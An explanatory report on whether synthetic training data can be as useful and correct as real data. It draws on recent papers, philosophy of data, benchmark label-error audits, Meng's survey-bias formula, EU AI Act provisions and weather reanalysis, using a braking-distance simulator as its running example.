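# Synthetic and Real Training Data: Usefulness and Correctness

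## What is synthetic data, and what does a learner take from training data?

Synthetic data are training examples produced by a set of rules, a simulator or a trained model. Real data are records observed, measured or collected from the world, including text that people wrote. This report calls a system that trains on either kind a learner, and whatever produces synthetic data a generator. *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline* (Kapania, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) traces the use of simulation to relieve data shortages back to at least the 1970s. For much of the past decade, supporters of synthetic data were mostly interested in privacy and fairness. They hoped to replace sensitive records with artificial ones, or to add examples of groups that a dataset had too few of.

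The question of how far such data can stand in for real data became pressing because the supply of human text has a limit. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, put the usable stock of public human-written text at around 300 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and forecast that language models would use all of it between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued. Synthetic text is meanwhile a standard part of training large language models, as Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) note in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*

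The best-documented recent case is *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026), in which a university in Abu Dhabi released six language models together with their training data. Pre-training is the long first stage that gives a language model most of its knowledge. About 10 trillion of the tokens used in that stage are synthetic, and four of the six models share a corpus of 22 trillion tokens. The large commercial laboratories disclose less, though the European Union's AI Act now requires them to publish a summary of what they trained on. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) examines this requirement. According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the company used synthetic text, images, video and audio from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and more specialised generators, partly to cover domains, languages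 and tasks where data are scarce. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, lists synthetic text and images. Neither company says how much of its training data is synthetic.

### How training works

Mechanically, a learner is a formula with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters. Take a supermarket scale with a camera that has to name the fruit lying on it. Each training example is a photograph together with the right answer, "banana" or "pear", and that answer is the label. Training repeats a short cycle:

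1. The learner receives a photograph and assigns a probability to every fruit on its list.
2. The training program compares this prediction with the label and computes one number, the loss. A common choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the learner gave to the right fruit. A probability of 0.9 costs about 0.1, a probability of 0.5 about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 about 4.6.
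3. The program works out, for each parameter, which direction of change would lower the loss, and shifts all the parameters slightly that way.

After many rounds, the developers test whether the learner can generalise, which means doing well on new cases. They use photographs held out of training. A learner that had only memorised its examples would do well on the training photographs and badly on the held-out ones.

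A distribution is a set of possible cases with a frequency for each, such as 40% bananas, 30% apples, 1% quinces and so on. The new cases that the scale has to handle come from its target distribution, which is the fruit that customers will put on it, in the proportions they bring it. That includes bruised apples and fruit in knotted plastic bags or poor light. A set of studio photographs with no plastic bags can have the right label on every picture and still not match the target distribution.

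Language models go through the same cycle, except that nobody has to attach the labels. The model predicts the next token of a text, and the token that follows is the label. The K2 Team therefore describe a single document as a whole dataset, in which every token is the label for the text before it. If a document contains the line "2+2=5", the "5" is a wrong label, but the tokens around it may all be good labels.

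The loss in this cycle depends only on the example, its label and the current parameters, not on where the example came from. If a camera and a graphics program produced identical images, the two copies would change a given learner's parameters by exactly the same amount. The learner takes from its data the sum of many small adjustments, and common cases affect this sum more than rare ones because they contribute more often. Any difference in value between synthetic and real data must therefore come from which examples a dataset contains, how they are labeled, and how often they appear.

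### Where synthetic data come from

Synthetic records get their content from quite different sources, depending on how they are made. The legal scholars Cofone, Strandburg and Tilmes (2026), in *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law*, argue that the assumptions about the world behind the data matter at least as much as how closely the data derive from collected records. A simulation can produce trustworthy records when those assumptions are sound, as with gravity or a game's rules, even if its builders collected little or no data from the world. Data based on bad assumptions can misrepresent the world even when they are made directly from real records.

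Correctness is clearest in arithmetic, board games and formal proofs, where exact rules determine whether a record is right. For *It's All Training* (2026), the French company PleIAs and its academic partners filled about 3,000 templates for mathematics problems with random values and recomputed each answer. The K2 Team appended questions to ordinary web pages, such as how many times the letter "g" occurs in the text, and used a program to find the answers. The rules don't determine which questions to ask or how often. The K2 Team started its mathematics data from about 250 million problems, over 80% of which came from automatic procedures. The researchers expected the problems with the longest solutions to be the hardest, but found that most were requests to factor a large number or check whether it is prime.

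A simulator works from a theory of the world. A driving simulator, for example, computes a car's path from equations of motion and the street's appearance from the geometry of light. A synthetic record's source model is the theory or rule system within which the record is true. In a simulator, the source model, the settings the builders choose and the things they leave out determine the content of the data. If nobody programmed drizzle, the simulator will never produce a wet windscreen.

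Most of the synthetic text used to train language models is written by other language models. Its content depends on the developers' prompt and on the probabilities the generator learned from its own training data, including some that nobody wanted. The K2 Team had GPT-OSS-120B, an openly released OpenAI model, write 259 million programming tasks, and 73% of them ended with "Good luck!", often with a rocket emoji. The team removed the phrase but worried more about less obvious repetition, since a language model given the same prompt repeatedly tends to write similar tasks. Each prompt therefore combined one of 1,304 reference implementations of algorithms and data structures, a random snippet of real code, and random settings for difficulty, style and field of application. Even tasks on the same concept then shared only about 1% of their five-token sequences.

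Rewriting gives developers more control over the facts. They give the generator a real document and ask for a new version. The document supplies the substance, and the generator supplies the wording, along with any omissions or inventions. Niklaus and colleagues turned web pages into tutorials, lists of frequently asked questions, tables, and word problems with worked solutions. In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia's researchers obtained 2.1 trillion new tokens by applying five rewriting prompts to web pages they had graded as medium-high in quality. PleIAs moved further from its sources. SYNTH, its corpus in *It's All Training*, consists of almost 80 billion tokens of questions, answers, reasoning and exercises, most of them generated from 58,698 Wikipedia articles.

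Finally, a learner can generate its own training data, provided that something filters out the bad data. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (Li, Sun and Deng, 2026) expresses this as a formula. For a prompt *x*, the learner proposes an answer *y* with probability π(*y*|*x*). An acceptance test *a*(*x*,*y*) equals 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it fails. The accepted answers follow a distribution proportional to π(*y*|*x*) · *a*(*x*,*y*). Suppose a learner answers "What is 17 × 23?" correctly, with 391, in 30 attempts out of 100. The test keeps only those 30, so the next round of training contains only correct answers to that question. But a solution that the learner never proposes cannot enter the data, however good the test is, because π(*y*|*x*) is zero for that solution and so the product is zero too.

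A closely related method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, uses test scores to update the parameters directly instead of first collecting the answers that pass. The update makes answers more probable if they score above a baseline and less probable if they score below it. Without a test, the learner trains on its own unfiltered output, and repeated rounds of this can lead to model collapse, a loss of quality or variety.

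### "Synthetic" does not mean "fake"

Li and colleagues define training material as synthetic if an automated pipeline produced it. The word implies nothing about truth, since the product 391 is equally correct whether it comes from a machine or a schoolteacher. Besides text, their definition covers preferences, rewards and the verdicts of a verifier (a procedure, person or model that accepts or rejects generated examples) when a machine supplies them. Kapania and colleagues take a similar view of the scores that one language model gives to another's output, because those scores replace labels that human raters would otherwise have provided.

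By this definition, many datasets are mixed. A real photograph may have a caption written by a model. Anthropic lists speech-to-text systems among its sources of synthetic data, and their transcripts would normally be machine-written versions of what a person really said. For *Nemotron 3 Nano*, Nvidia's team had a language model translate foreign web pages into English. In the pipelines that Li and colleagues discuss, the question and the final answer can come from a real dataset while the learner generates the steps between them.

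Data collected as real can also contain synthetic parts, since web pages collected today include machine-written text. In one experiment in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) kept only pages from web archives dated before 2023 to reduce the amount of machine-written text in the data they treated as natural. It seems more accurate to apply "real" and "synthetic" to the parts of a record (the image, the label, the fact, the wording) than to whole datasets.

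### What "useful" means

A dataset is useful to the extent that a learner trained on it performs well on the target distribution, for a given amount of data or computation. Datasets must be compared at the same amount because almost any dataset looks good if its rival gets a smaller budget. Developers of language models seldom have the target distribution, so they measure performance on a substitute. Niklaus and colleagues repeatedly trained a 1.2-billion-parameter learner on about 21 billion tokens, using different data each time, and averaged its scores on 12 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Roberts and colleagues used held-out loss, which measures how well the learner predicts text that they kept out of training.

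A score of this kind depends on both the dataset and the learner. The K2 Team compared three mixtures of web text, mathematics and other material, and projected that the mixture that did best in trials with 1.5 billion parameters would do worst at 32 billion. Small learners gained quickly from the mathematics and then stopped gaining, whereas web text became more useful as capacity grew.

Generating data also uses up computation. For a learner with *N* parameters that trains on *D* tokens, of which a share *R* are rewrites from a generator with *N*ᵣ parameters, Roberts and colleagues estimate the total number of arithmetic operations as

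*C* = 6*ND* + 4*N*ᵣ*RD*.

The 6 covers prediction and adjustment during training, and the 4 covers processing each source document and writing the new version. If the generator is as large as the learner and every token is a rewrite, the total is 10*ND* instead of 6*ND*. The same compute could train the learner on two thirds more real text. If the generator is a tenth of the learner's size, rewriting adds about 7% to the training compute.

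The claim that synthetic data are "as useful as" real data can therefore mean several things. One is that synthetic data can replace real data without hurting performance. PleIAs attempted this with SYNTH, whose learners train on no web crawl, although the data still depend on human writing through the Wikipedia articles and whatever the generators had trained on. Another is that adding synthetic data to real data improves performance. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), Nvidia's researchers report that adding synthetic legal datasets to the pre-training of a smaller model raised its average on a stand-in for LegalBench, a test of legal reasoning, from 64.6 to 74.7. This is good evidence that the legal data helped when combined with the other training data, but it doesn't show how well they would have worked alone. The experiments in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) separate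 the two meanings by training about 600 learners on natural text only, synthetic text only, or mixtures with one third or two thirds synthetic text.

On the remaining reading, the question is whether synthetic data give the same result for less money, labour or computation. The answer depends on the alternative. In what Roberts and colleagues call the compute-limited setting, real text is plentiful, and a rewrite has to be more useful than the new real text the learner could have trained on with the same computation. In their data-limited setting, there is only a fixed stock of real text (5 billion tokens in their experiments), and the alternative is to train on it again. A rewrite that is less useful than new real text may still be more useful there than a fifth pass over the old text.

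## What does it mean for data to be correct?

People call data correct in four different senses, and a dataset can be correct in one sense and wrong in another. A very simple simulator is enough to show this. It computes how far a car travels between the moment its brakes take hold and the moment it stops. A car of mass *m* and speed *v* has kinetic energy ½*mv*². The road slows it with a force of μ*mg*, where μ is the friction coefficient between tyre and road and *g* is the acceleration of gravity, 9.81 m/s². The car stops when this force, acting over the distance *d*, has used up the energy, so μ*mgd* = ½*mv*². The mass cancels, which leaves

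*d* = *v*²/(2μ*g*).

At 20 m/s (72 km/h), the formula gives a braking distance of about 29 m on a dry road (μ = 0.7) and about 204 m on ice (μ = 0.1). Suppose developers use the formula to train a model that warns drivers when they follow another car too closely. They generate a million records of speed, friction coefficient and braking distance, all for dry roads. A driver in Lapland then relies on the system on icy roads in January.

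### Four senses of "correct"

A record is true within its source model if it satisfies the simulator's equation. The record "20 m/s, 0.7, 29.1 m" does, and so do the other 999,999 unless the program has a bug. Logicians call this truth in a structure, a notion that goes back to Alfred Tarski. A structure is a set of objects together with relations and operations on them, and a sentence is true or false relative to it. "There is a smallest number" is true in the natural numbers but false in the integers, because the negative integers go on forever. The simulator's speeds, coefficients and distances form a structure too. This kind of truth means little unless someone fixes the structure in advance, because one can write a rule afterwards to fit almost any table of records.

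A record is true of the world if real cars behave as it states. This follows the correspondence theory of truth, which holds that a statement is true if things are the way it describes them. (The main rival, the coherence theory, makes truth depend on how well statements agree with each other.) The dry-road records may also be true in this sense, at least roughly. The formula leaves out slopes, air resistance and tyre heating, so a real car will rarely stop after exactly 29.1 m. Anyone who calls the record true needs to say how large an error they accept.

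Representativeness is a property of whole datasets. A dataset is representative if its cases occur in the same proportions and combinations as in the target distribution. The Lapland driver's target distribution is full of ice and packed snow, and the million records contain neither.

A dataset is fit for its purpose if a learner trained on it does the job well enough. The dry-road records fail this test too. Since μ never varies in them, they fit the formula μ*v*²/(0.98*g*) as well as the correct one. On ice, the wrong formula gives a braking distance of 4 m. A learner that ignored μ would predict 29 m, but after 29 m on ice the real car would still be moving at about 18.5 m/s.

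### Which senses imply which

None of the four senses implies any of the others. The table gives five examples, assuming that the formula is roughly accurate on real roads. The first four datasets are for the driver in Lapland, and the last is for a driver in a milder region where one stop in a thousand happens on ice.

| Dataset | True in *v*²/(2μ*g*)? | True of real cars? | Representative? | Fit for the purpose? |
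|---|---|---|---|---|
| A million simulated stops on dry roads | Yes | Roughly | No | No |
| A million simulated stops, half on ice and half on dry roads | Yes | Roughly | No | Yes |
| Simulated stops in the right winter mix, from a program that omits the 2 | No | No | Only in speeds and roads | No |
| Simulated stops in the right winter mix, with 20% added to every distance | No | No | Only in speeds and roads | Yes, for cautious warnings |
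| A random sample of 1,000 measured stops from the milder region | Roughly | Yes | Yes | No |

The program that omits the 2 doubles every distance. Its records are true according to the equation the programmer actually wrote, *v*²/(μ*g*), but false of real cars. Truth in a source model therefore implies truth about the world only if the model describes the world well enough under the conditions in question. A record can also be true of the world but false in the source model. If a test driver stops within 27 m going uphill, a record of that distance is correct but doesn't satisfy an equation for level roads.

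The 1,000 measured stops are a fair sample, but they will contain only about one stop on ice, and there is a 37% chance that they contain none. The set that is half ice exaggerates how often people brake on ice, but it gives the learner enough icy stops to learn from. Adding 20% to every distance makes every record false, but this does little harm if the system only has to warn people early. An accident investigator who used the same records to work out a car's speed from its skid marks would get an estimate about 9% too low.

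A representative dataset can consist of false records. Suppose two drivers brake at the same speed on the same road and stop after 28 m and 31 m, and a clerk swaps the two distances. Both records are now false, but the speeds, coefficients and distances still occur in the same combinations as before, so a learner that doesn't see the drivers' names would learn the same thing.

### Suppes on theories and data

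*Models of Data*, by the philosopher Suppes (1962), argues that scientists never compare a theory, such as this equation, with raw experience. In his example, a psychological experiment, a person presses one of two keys, and then a light comes on above one of them to reinforce the choice of that key. According to the theory, if a response has probability *p* and is reinforced, its probability on the next trial is (1 − θ)*p* + θ, where θ is a learning rate. If the light reinforces the other key, the probability drops to (1 − θ)*p*. The theory describes infinite sequences of trials and a quantity θ that nobody can observe, while a laboratory has data from about 40 people with 600 trials each.

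Suppes therefore placed several levels between the theory and the experiment. One of them is the model of the data, with "model" in the logician's sense. The 40 recorded sequences are a "possible realization" of the data. They count as a model of the data only if the lights came on with frequencies close enough to the probabilities that the experimenter intended. Statistical tests check whether those frequencies were the same for every person, stayed constant over time and did not depend on earlier trials. The tests show whether the experiment was well run, regardless of whether the learning theory is right. The lowest level covers everything that experimenters control without formal statistics, such as loud noises and bad odors.

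Some of the errors these tests catch exist only in the collection as a whole. Suppes mentions experimenters who wanted to reinforce a response 60% of the time and arranged for exactly six reinforcements in every block of ten trials. Each trial is fine on its own, but chance would produce exactly six in a block only about one time in four, and in ten blocks in a row only about one time in a million. Suppes also doubted that any finite list of tests could be enough. If the tests for order look back at most four trials, a sceptic can construct data with a pattern that spans five. This worry seems to apply at least as strongly to synthetic datasets, since a generator's output can pass every test its developers run and still be wrong in some way they didn't think of.

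Karaca (2018), in *Lessons from the Large Hadron Collider for model-based experimentation*, disputes Suppes's hierarchy as an account of present-day particle physics and adds a model of how the data are acquired. Data acquisition also matters in braking tests, because the way testers select and time the stops affects the distances they report.

### Records that refer to no event

A measured record is about something that happened. "This car stopped after 31 m on Tuesday morning" is true or false depending on what the car did that morning. *Epistemology of synthetic data in Machine Learning* (Bouten, 2025) draws on work in the philosophy of science that distinguishes real data, which require some physical interaction with the thing measured, however indirect, from synthetic data, which are "virtual measurements" made without any.

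No car made the simulator's 29.1 m stop, so it makes more sense to read the record as a conditional claim than as a report of an event: if a car brakes from 20 m/s on a level road with a friction coefficient of 0.7, it stops after about 29 m. A test on a track could refute that claim. To judge a synthetic record like this one, we need to know its conditions and how much error to tolerate. Some synthetic records don't need to be read this way. "17 × 23 = 391" is a statement of arithmetic, and a generated sentence that names a real person and a date is an ordinary factual claim.

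A record means something different when the outcome is partly random. If stopping distances vary by a few metres under identical conditions, a simulator might draw its distances at random from that range. A single record of 33 m then means only that such a stop can happen. Correctness depends largely on whether distances across the whole dataset are distributed as they are in real stops.

In other fields the conditional is much harder to check. Cofone and colleagues discuss Amazon's attempt to rank job applicants with a system that was trained on past résumés, most of them from men, and that marked women down. One could try to correct this by adding simulated résumés of successful women. Each would represent a hypothetical person and imply that someone with this background would do well in the job. To check whether that is true, the company would have to know what makes its employees successful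 and whether the signs of success differ between men and women. If its assumptions are wrong, the enlarged dataset looks more complete but may mislead people about the women it was supposed to help.

### Data as interventions

*Synthetic Data and the Shifting Ground of Truth* (Offenhuber, 2025) draws a more radical conclusion from the missing event. Its argument mainly concerns synthetic data that imitate existing datasets and training data that are invented outright. It argues that because such data refer to nothing outside themselves, they can't be judged by how well they represent a population. They can be judged only by their effects, such as how well they protect privacy or how well a model predicts after training on them.

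Offenhuber adds that data used as evidence must be traceable to their origin, whereas developers of synthetic data start from the result they want. If a vision system fails to recognise people in hats, they paint hats onto the training images. If they have too few scans of a rare brain tumour, they generate some and then measure how well the learner recognises real tumours. Microsoft's Face Synthetics dataset consists of rendered faces with random features, expressions and lighting, and is designed more for variety than for demographic accuracy. Offenhuber concludes that the trained learner, rather than the data, is now expected to correspond to the world, and that synthetic data are best understood as interventions.

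On this view, a dataset can still be wrong. The dry-road records are a bad intervention for the Lapland driver because they lead the learner to make dangerous predictions on ice. Offenhuber also seems right that training data can work without being faithful, as the half-ice dataset shows. But the view is hard to apply to test data, because at least one dataset has to be true of the world. To find out whether the generated tumours helped, researchers need scans of real patients with correct diagnoses. They can't also judge those scans by their effect on the learner, because they need the scans to measure that effect.

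Developers also can't tell from a bad test score what to repair. A learner may fail on ice because the data contain no icy roads, or because they wrongly give a braking distance of 29 m on icy roads. These problems need different remedies, and to tell them apart someone has to check whether the records are true. For rare situations, there may be no informative score at all. Offenhuber concedes that it is hard to test how a trained learner behaves on outliers, and people often want synthetic data for these cases.

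It also seems too quick to conclude that a record represents nothing because it refers to no event. Read as a conditional, the 29.1 m record represents something, and an experiment can show that it is wrong. The argument is more convincing for faces with randomised features, where the developers never meant the mix of faces to match any population, although a label for the nose must still mark the nose's position in the image.

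### Ground truth as a construction

Machine learning researchers call the labels or values they treat as correct "ground truth". Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, argue that every ground truth is a human construction. Someone decides where and when to observe, which features to record, which labels exist and who assigns them. Different decisions would give the same task a different ground truth. They apply this to instrument readings as much as to expert opinion and synthetic data.

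One of their examples comes from Mars. Researchers trained a learner to sort the planet's surface into 14 types of terrain, and it reached an accuracy of 74%. They then assigned the same pixels to 5 broader classes, and a new learner reached 92%. Högberg and colleagues say that nobody can tell which ground truth is the "right" one without knowing the use. A team that has to choose a landing site for a rover may or may not need the finer distinctions. (The two accuracies are not directly comparable either, since telling 5 classes apart is an easier task.)

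A widely used mushroom dataset puts species of unknown edibility in the "poisonous" class. This is sensible for someone deciding what to eat, but it introduces an error into estimates of what share of mushrooms is poisonous. Because the published labels no longer show which species were unknown, the error can't be corrected from the labels alone.

Högberg and colleagues conclude from such cases that a ground truth is reliable in a particular context, which its makers should specify. They call this situated reliability, and recommend that researchers build several ground truths for the same problem and compare the results.

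Högberg and colleagues don't claim that all labels are equally good, and their evidence suggests that some are better than others. They describe public MRI data whose undocumented processing had made the task artificially easy. When researchers applied the resulting system to newly collected scans, its performance dropped by 47%. This drop is evidence against the dataset only because the new scans provide a check that the dataset's makers had not constructed. Högberg and colleagues also accept that some disagreement between labellers comes from inattention or lack of expertise, and they write of "possibly better" choices.

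Choosing a question is separate from answering it. People decide whether a braking distance starts when the driver touches the pedal or when the car begins to slow down. At 20 m/s, a difference of a tenth of a second adds 2 m. People also choose the unit, in this case the metre. After these choices, how far the car travels does not depend on anyone's decision, and a record of 29 m on ice at that speed is wrong. Similarly, labelling a poisonous mushroom "edible" is an error however the dataset was made.

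The constructionist view is strongest where the answer depends on people's judgment. Careful readers from different cultures can disagree about whether a sentence sounds negative, and a majority vote hides that disagreement. Such labels may have no single best answer. So the title's claim that a ground truth is "not an Objective Truth" holds for some labels but is too strong for stopping distances. We also can't tell from the constructionist argument how often observed data contain plain errors.

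### Definitions in standards and law

The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC) jointly publish international standards for data that use several of these senses under different names. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) defines "ground truth" as the value of the target variable for a particular item of labelled data. A note adds that this value need not match the real one. By this definition, a label of 29 m for an icy road would be ground truth even though it is false.

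The term "accuracy" brings in truth about the world. Under the ISO/IEC definition on the web page *Accuracy*, data are accurate to the degree that they give the right value for some property of "a concept or event" in the context where people use them. The definition covers two kinds of accuracy. Syntactic accuracy requires a value to have an admissible form, so "2g.1" fails as a distance. Semantic accuracy depends on what the value means, and 29.1 m on ice is semantically inaccurate. The words "concept or event" are helpful for synthetic data because a record can be accurate about a kind of situation even if it doesn't describe a particular event that happened.

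Data quality is broader than correctness. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024) defines it as meeting an organisation's requirements for a specified context, which amounts to fitness for purpose. The definition covers both collected and synthetic data, so judging data by their purpose is less specific to synthetic data than Offenhuber suggests.

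The European Union's AI Act combines these senses of correctness in one legal duty. Article 10 covers high-risk AI systems, such as those the law lists for certain sensitive uses. The amended text, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's intended purpose. The data must also be as complete and error-free as possible. A recital in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* includes labels in these requirements.

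Freedom from errors mostly concerns individual records, while representativeness concerns the dataset as a whole. How strictly both apply depends on the system's intended purpose. Developers may meet the criteria by combining datasets, so a dry-road dataset could pass together with a winter one. The data must also take account of the geographical and functional setting in which people will use the system, as far as the purpose requires. A million dry-road records would violate this provision more clearly than the others if the system were used in Lapland.

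Article 10 doesn't mention synthetic data or exempt them from its criteria. It requires developers to formulate their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure and represent, which is particularly relevant to simulators. For the braking records, these would include the assumption that the formula holds on real roads and the choice of 0.7 for μ.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses that the law lists and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Even then, Article 10 would not apply directly to a braking system built into a car. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I*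 lists the EU's motor-vehicle regulations among the product laws, and under the site's *Article 2* only a few other provisions of the Act apply directly to products in that part of the list.

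## Are data correct because they were observed?

Observation alone doesn't make data correct. When braking distances are measured, the measuring wheel can be faulty, a clerk can write down the wrong figure, and the test driver may drive only on sunny days. Yet people who compare synthetic with real data usually treat the real data as the standard. If a model trained on simulated braking distances does worse than one trained on measured distances, they blame the simulator, which is reasonable only if the measured distances are right.

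### Wrong labels

In most image datasets, a camera supplies the picture and a person or a program supplies the label. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched for wrong labels in ten widely used collections of images, text and audio. Checking every label by hand was impractical, so they used software to find the suspicious ones. For each dataset, a model predicted the labels of examples it had not trained on. The researchers compared these predictions with the given labels to estimate how often each class is mistaken for each other class (a tiger is more likely to be labeled "cheetah" than "CD player"). From this they estimated the total number of errors and flagged that many examples, starting with those where the model rated another label furthest above the given one.

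Five crowd workers then looked at each flagged example, or at each one in a random sample for the two largest datasets. They said whether the example showed the original label, the learner's suggestion, both or neither. The original label counted as an error if fewer than three of the five accepted it.

On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. The rate ranged from 0.15% in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to about 10% in QuickDraw, a set of 50 million quick sketches. In the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the workers confirmed 2,916 errors, or 5.8%. These figures are lower bounds because nobody checked the examples that the software had passed. However, "error" is used broadly here. Most of the workers agreed on the suggested replacement label for only 1,428 of the 2,916 ImageNet images. For the rest, both labels fitted, neither did,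 or the workers disagreed. This is consistent with Högberg and colleagues' argument that people construct a ground truth by choosing its categories.

Correcting the labels didn't change the models' ranking on the full benchmarks. But on the mislabelled examples, larger networks predicted the wrong labels more often than smaller ones, and the corrected labels less often. They had apparently learned the labellers' systematic mistakes. So errors in real data don't simply average out as noise, and a more capable model can be more likely to learn them.

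Recent tests of language models contain errors too, sometimes many more. FOLIO tests whether a model can translate English sentences into formal logic and draw the right conclusions. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) reports annotation errors in about 42.5% of the 275 items in FOLIO's validation set and in 42% of 100 items from MALLS, a similar dataset. When the researchers graded leading language models against the corrected answers, accuracy rose by 11 to 23 percentage points, because some correct answers had been marked wrong.

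*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) applies a method from educational testing that jointly estimates question difficulty and test-taker ability. Of the items the method flagged, 81% were mislabelled or had no objective answer, compared with 3% of the others. Some errors came from mechanical labelling rules, and others from older datasets whose labels the benchmark's builders had copied unchanged. Through such copying, one annotator's mistake can appear in several tests that look independent.

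The number of errors an audit finds depends on where the auditors look and who judges. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026) corrects a test about long documents, but its corrections come from questions where one system's confident answer was marked wrong, so the error rate of the whole test remains unknown. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) examines labels that record which of two answers a person preferred. The AI model Gemini 3.1 Pro judged 191 of the test labels to be wrong. At least two of three AI judges agreed on 118 errors, and all three agreed on only 38. It is also hard to say what makes a preference label wrong, since the AI judges may have different tastes from the person who chose.

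### Correct records, wrong proportions

A dataset can mislead even if every record in it is true. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for how far the average in a dataset lies from the average in the population it is supposed to describe. Suppose that the population has *N* members and that each has a value *G*, such as 1 for "vaccinated" and 0 for "not vaccinated". The dataset contains *n* of them, a share *f* = *n*/*N*. Then

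dataset average − population average = ρ × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × σ.

The standard deviation σ, which Meng calls the problem difficulty, measures how much the members differ from each other. The square root represents data quantity and shrinks to zero as the dataset approaches the whole population. Data quality is measured by ρ, the correlation between a member's value and whether the dataset includes that member. In a genuine random sample, ρ is close to zero because a member's value doesn't affect whether it is included.

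To derive the formula, let *R* be 1 for members in the dataset and 0 for all others. The dataset average equals the population average of *R* × *G* divided by *f*, the population average of *R*. Subtracting the population average of *G* leaves the covariance of *R* and *G* divided by *f*. That covariance is ρ × σ × √(*f*(1 − *f*)), and dividing it by *f* gives the formula. The derivation requires only that the recorded values are true, so the formula holds regardless of how anyone collected the data.

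Very small correlations can make a large sample much less accurate. From a survey on the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated a ρ of about −0.005 for voting for Donald Trump. If 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, answered a poll, and exactly half of all eligible voters supported Trump, this ρ would mean that about 0.95% of his supporters answered, compared with 1.05% of everyone else. The error would be 0.005 × √99 × 0.5, or about 0.025, so the poll would put Trump's support at 47.5% instead of 50%. A simple random sample of *m* people has a typical error of σ/√*m*, which here is 0.5/√*m*. This equals 0.025 when *m* = 400, so the poll of 2.3 million people would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400.

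Surveys of COVID-19 vaccination provided a real test, because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) separately counted the doses given. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, compared three surveys with that count:

| Survey | Typical number of responses | Overestimate in May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 percentage points |
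| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 per wave | 14 percentage points |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 per wave | 4.2 percentage points |

The Facebook survey's error was about 17 percentage points, over 80 times the margin of error of about 0.2 points that the usual formula gives for 250,000 responses. About half of US adults had received a first dose at the time, so σ was roughly 0.5, and a random sample of only (0.5/0.17)², or about 9, people would have a typical error of 0.17. Bradley and colleagues likewise estimated that the survey's effective sample size was less than 10 in April. With about 255 million adults in the country, an error this large requires a ρ of only about 0.01.

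The surveys overestimated uptake partly because of who answered them. People without a college degree were less likely to be vaccinated, and the Facebook survey underrepresented them by nearly 20 points, even after reweighting. But the Census Bureau adjusted for education and race, and its survey still overestimated uptake by more than ten points. Reweighting corrects only for characteristics that researchers know about and have measured. The small survey did better mainly because it drew on a panel chosen by postal address, and gave tablets and internet access to members who had none at home.

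Meng's formula applies to training as well. Let *G* be the change that an example would make to one of a learner's parameters at a given moment. The average change from the dataset then differs from the average over the target distribution by ρ × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × σ. If a web crawl picks up some kinds of page more readily than others, billions of further pages from the same crawl won't necessarily help. A skewed dataset can still be the better choice, as the braking records with too much ice were for the Lapland driver, because the learner needed the relation between friction and distance and the average distance didn't matter. Meng likewise treats data quality as relative to a particular study.

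Simulators can do better than surveys in this one respect. Meng remarks that researchers can seldom draw a random sample and record everyone in it, except in computer simulations. A simulator's users can make ρ as small as random sampling allows, but only for the simulated population, which may omit real conditions such as icy roads.

### Measurements that depend on theory

Weather reanalysis mixes measurement with simulation so thoroughly that researchers disagree about whether to call the result observation. A reanalysis reconstructs past weather over the whole globe, on a regular grid and at regular intervals, and developers of AI weather forecasters use it as training data. Instruments have never covered the globe that evenly, so a physical simulation fills the gaps. The simulation starts from the weather at one time and forecasts the weather a few hours later. A program then adjusts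 the forecast towards the measurements made around that later time, and the adjusted state becomes both the record for that hour and the starting point of the next forecast.

For a single temperature, the adjustment is a weighted average. Suppose the forecast is 10 °C with a typical error of 2 °C, and a thermometer reads 12 °C with a typical error of 1 °C. Each value gets a weight inversely proportional to the square of its typical error, so the thermometer counts four times as much as the forecast and the record becomes 11.6 °C. If the two errors are independent and their estimated sizes are right, the result has a typical error of about 0.9 °C, slightly smaller than the thermometer's. Far from any instrument, the record consists almost entirely of the forecast.

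In *Reanalyses and Observations*, the philosopher Parker (2016) asks what separates reanalyses from ordinary measurements. Both require inference from theory. For example, meteorologists correct rain gauge readings for drops that the wind carries past the gauge, and they often calculate humidity from the readings of a wet and a dry thermometer. Reanalysis also relies on forecasts, which link the weather at different times, but Parker sees no reason why equations of that kind must be less accurate than others. Reanalysis fills gaps too, but some of the best-known global temperature records, which people call observational, do the same by estimating values between distant stations.

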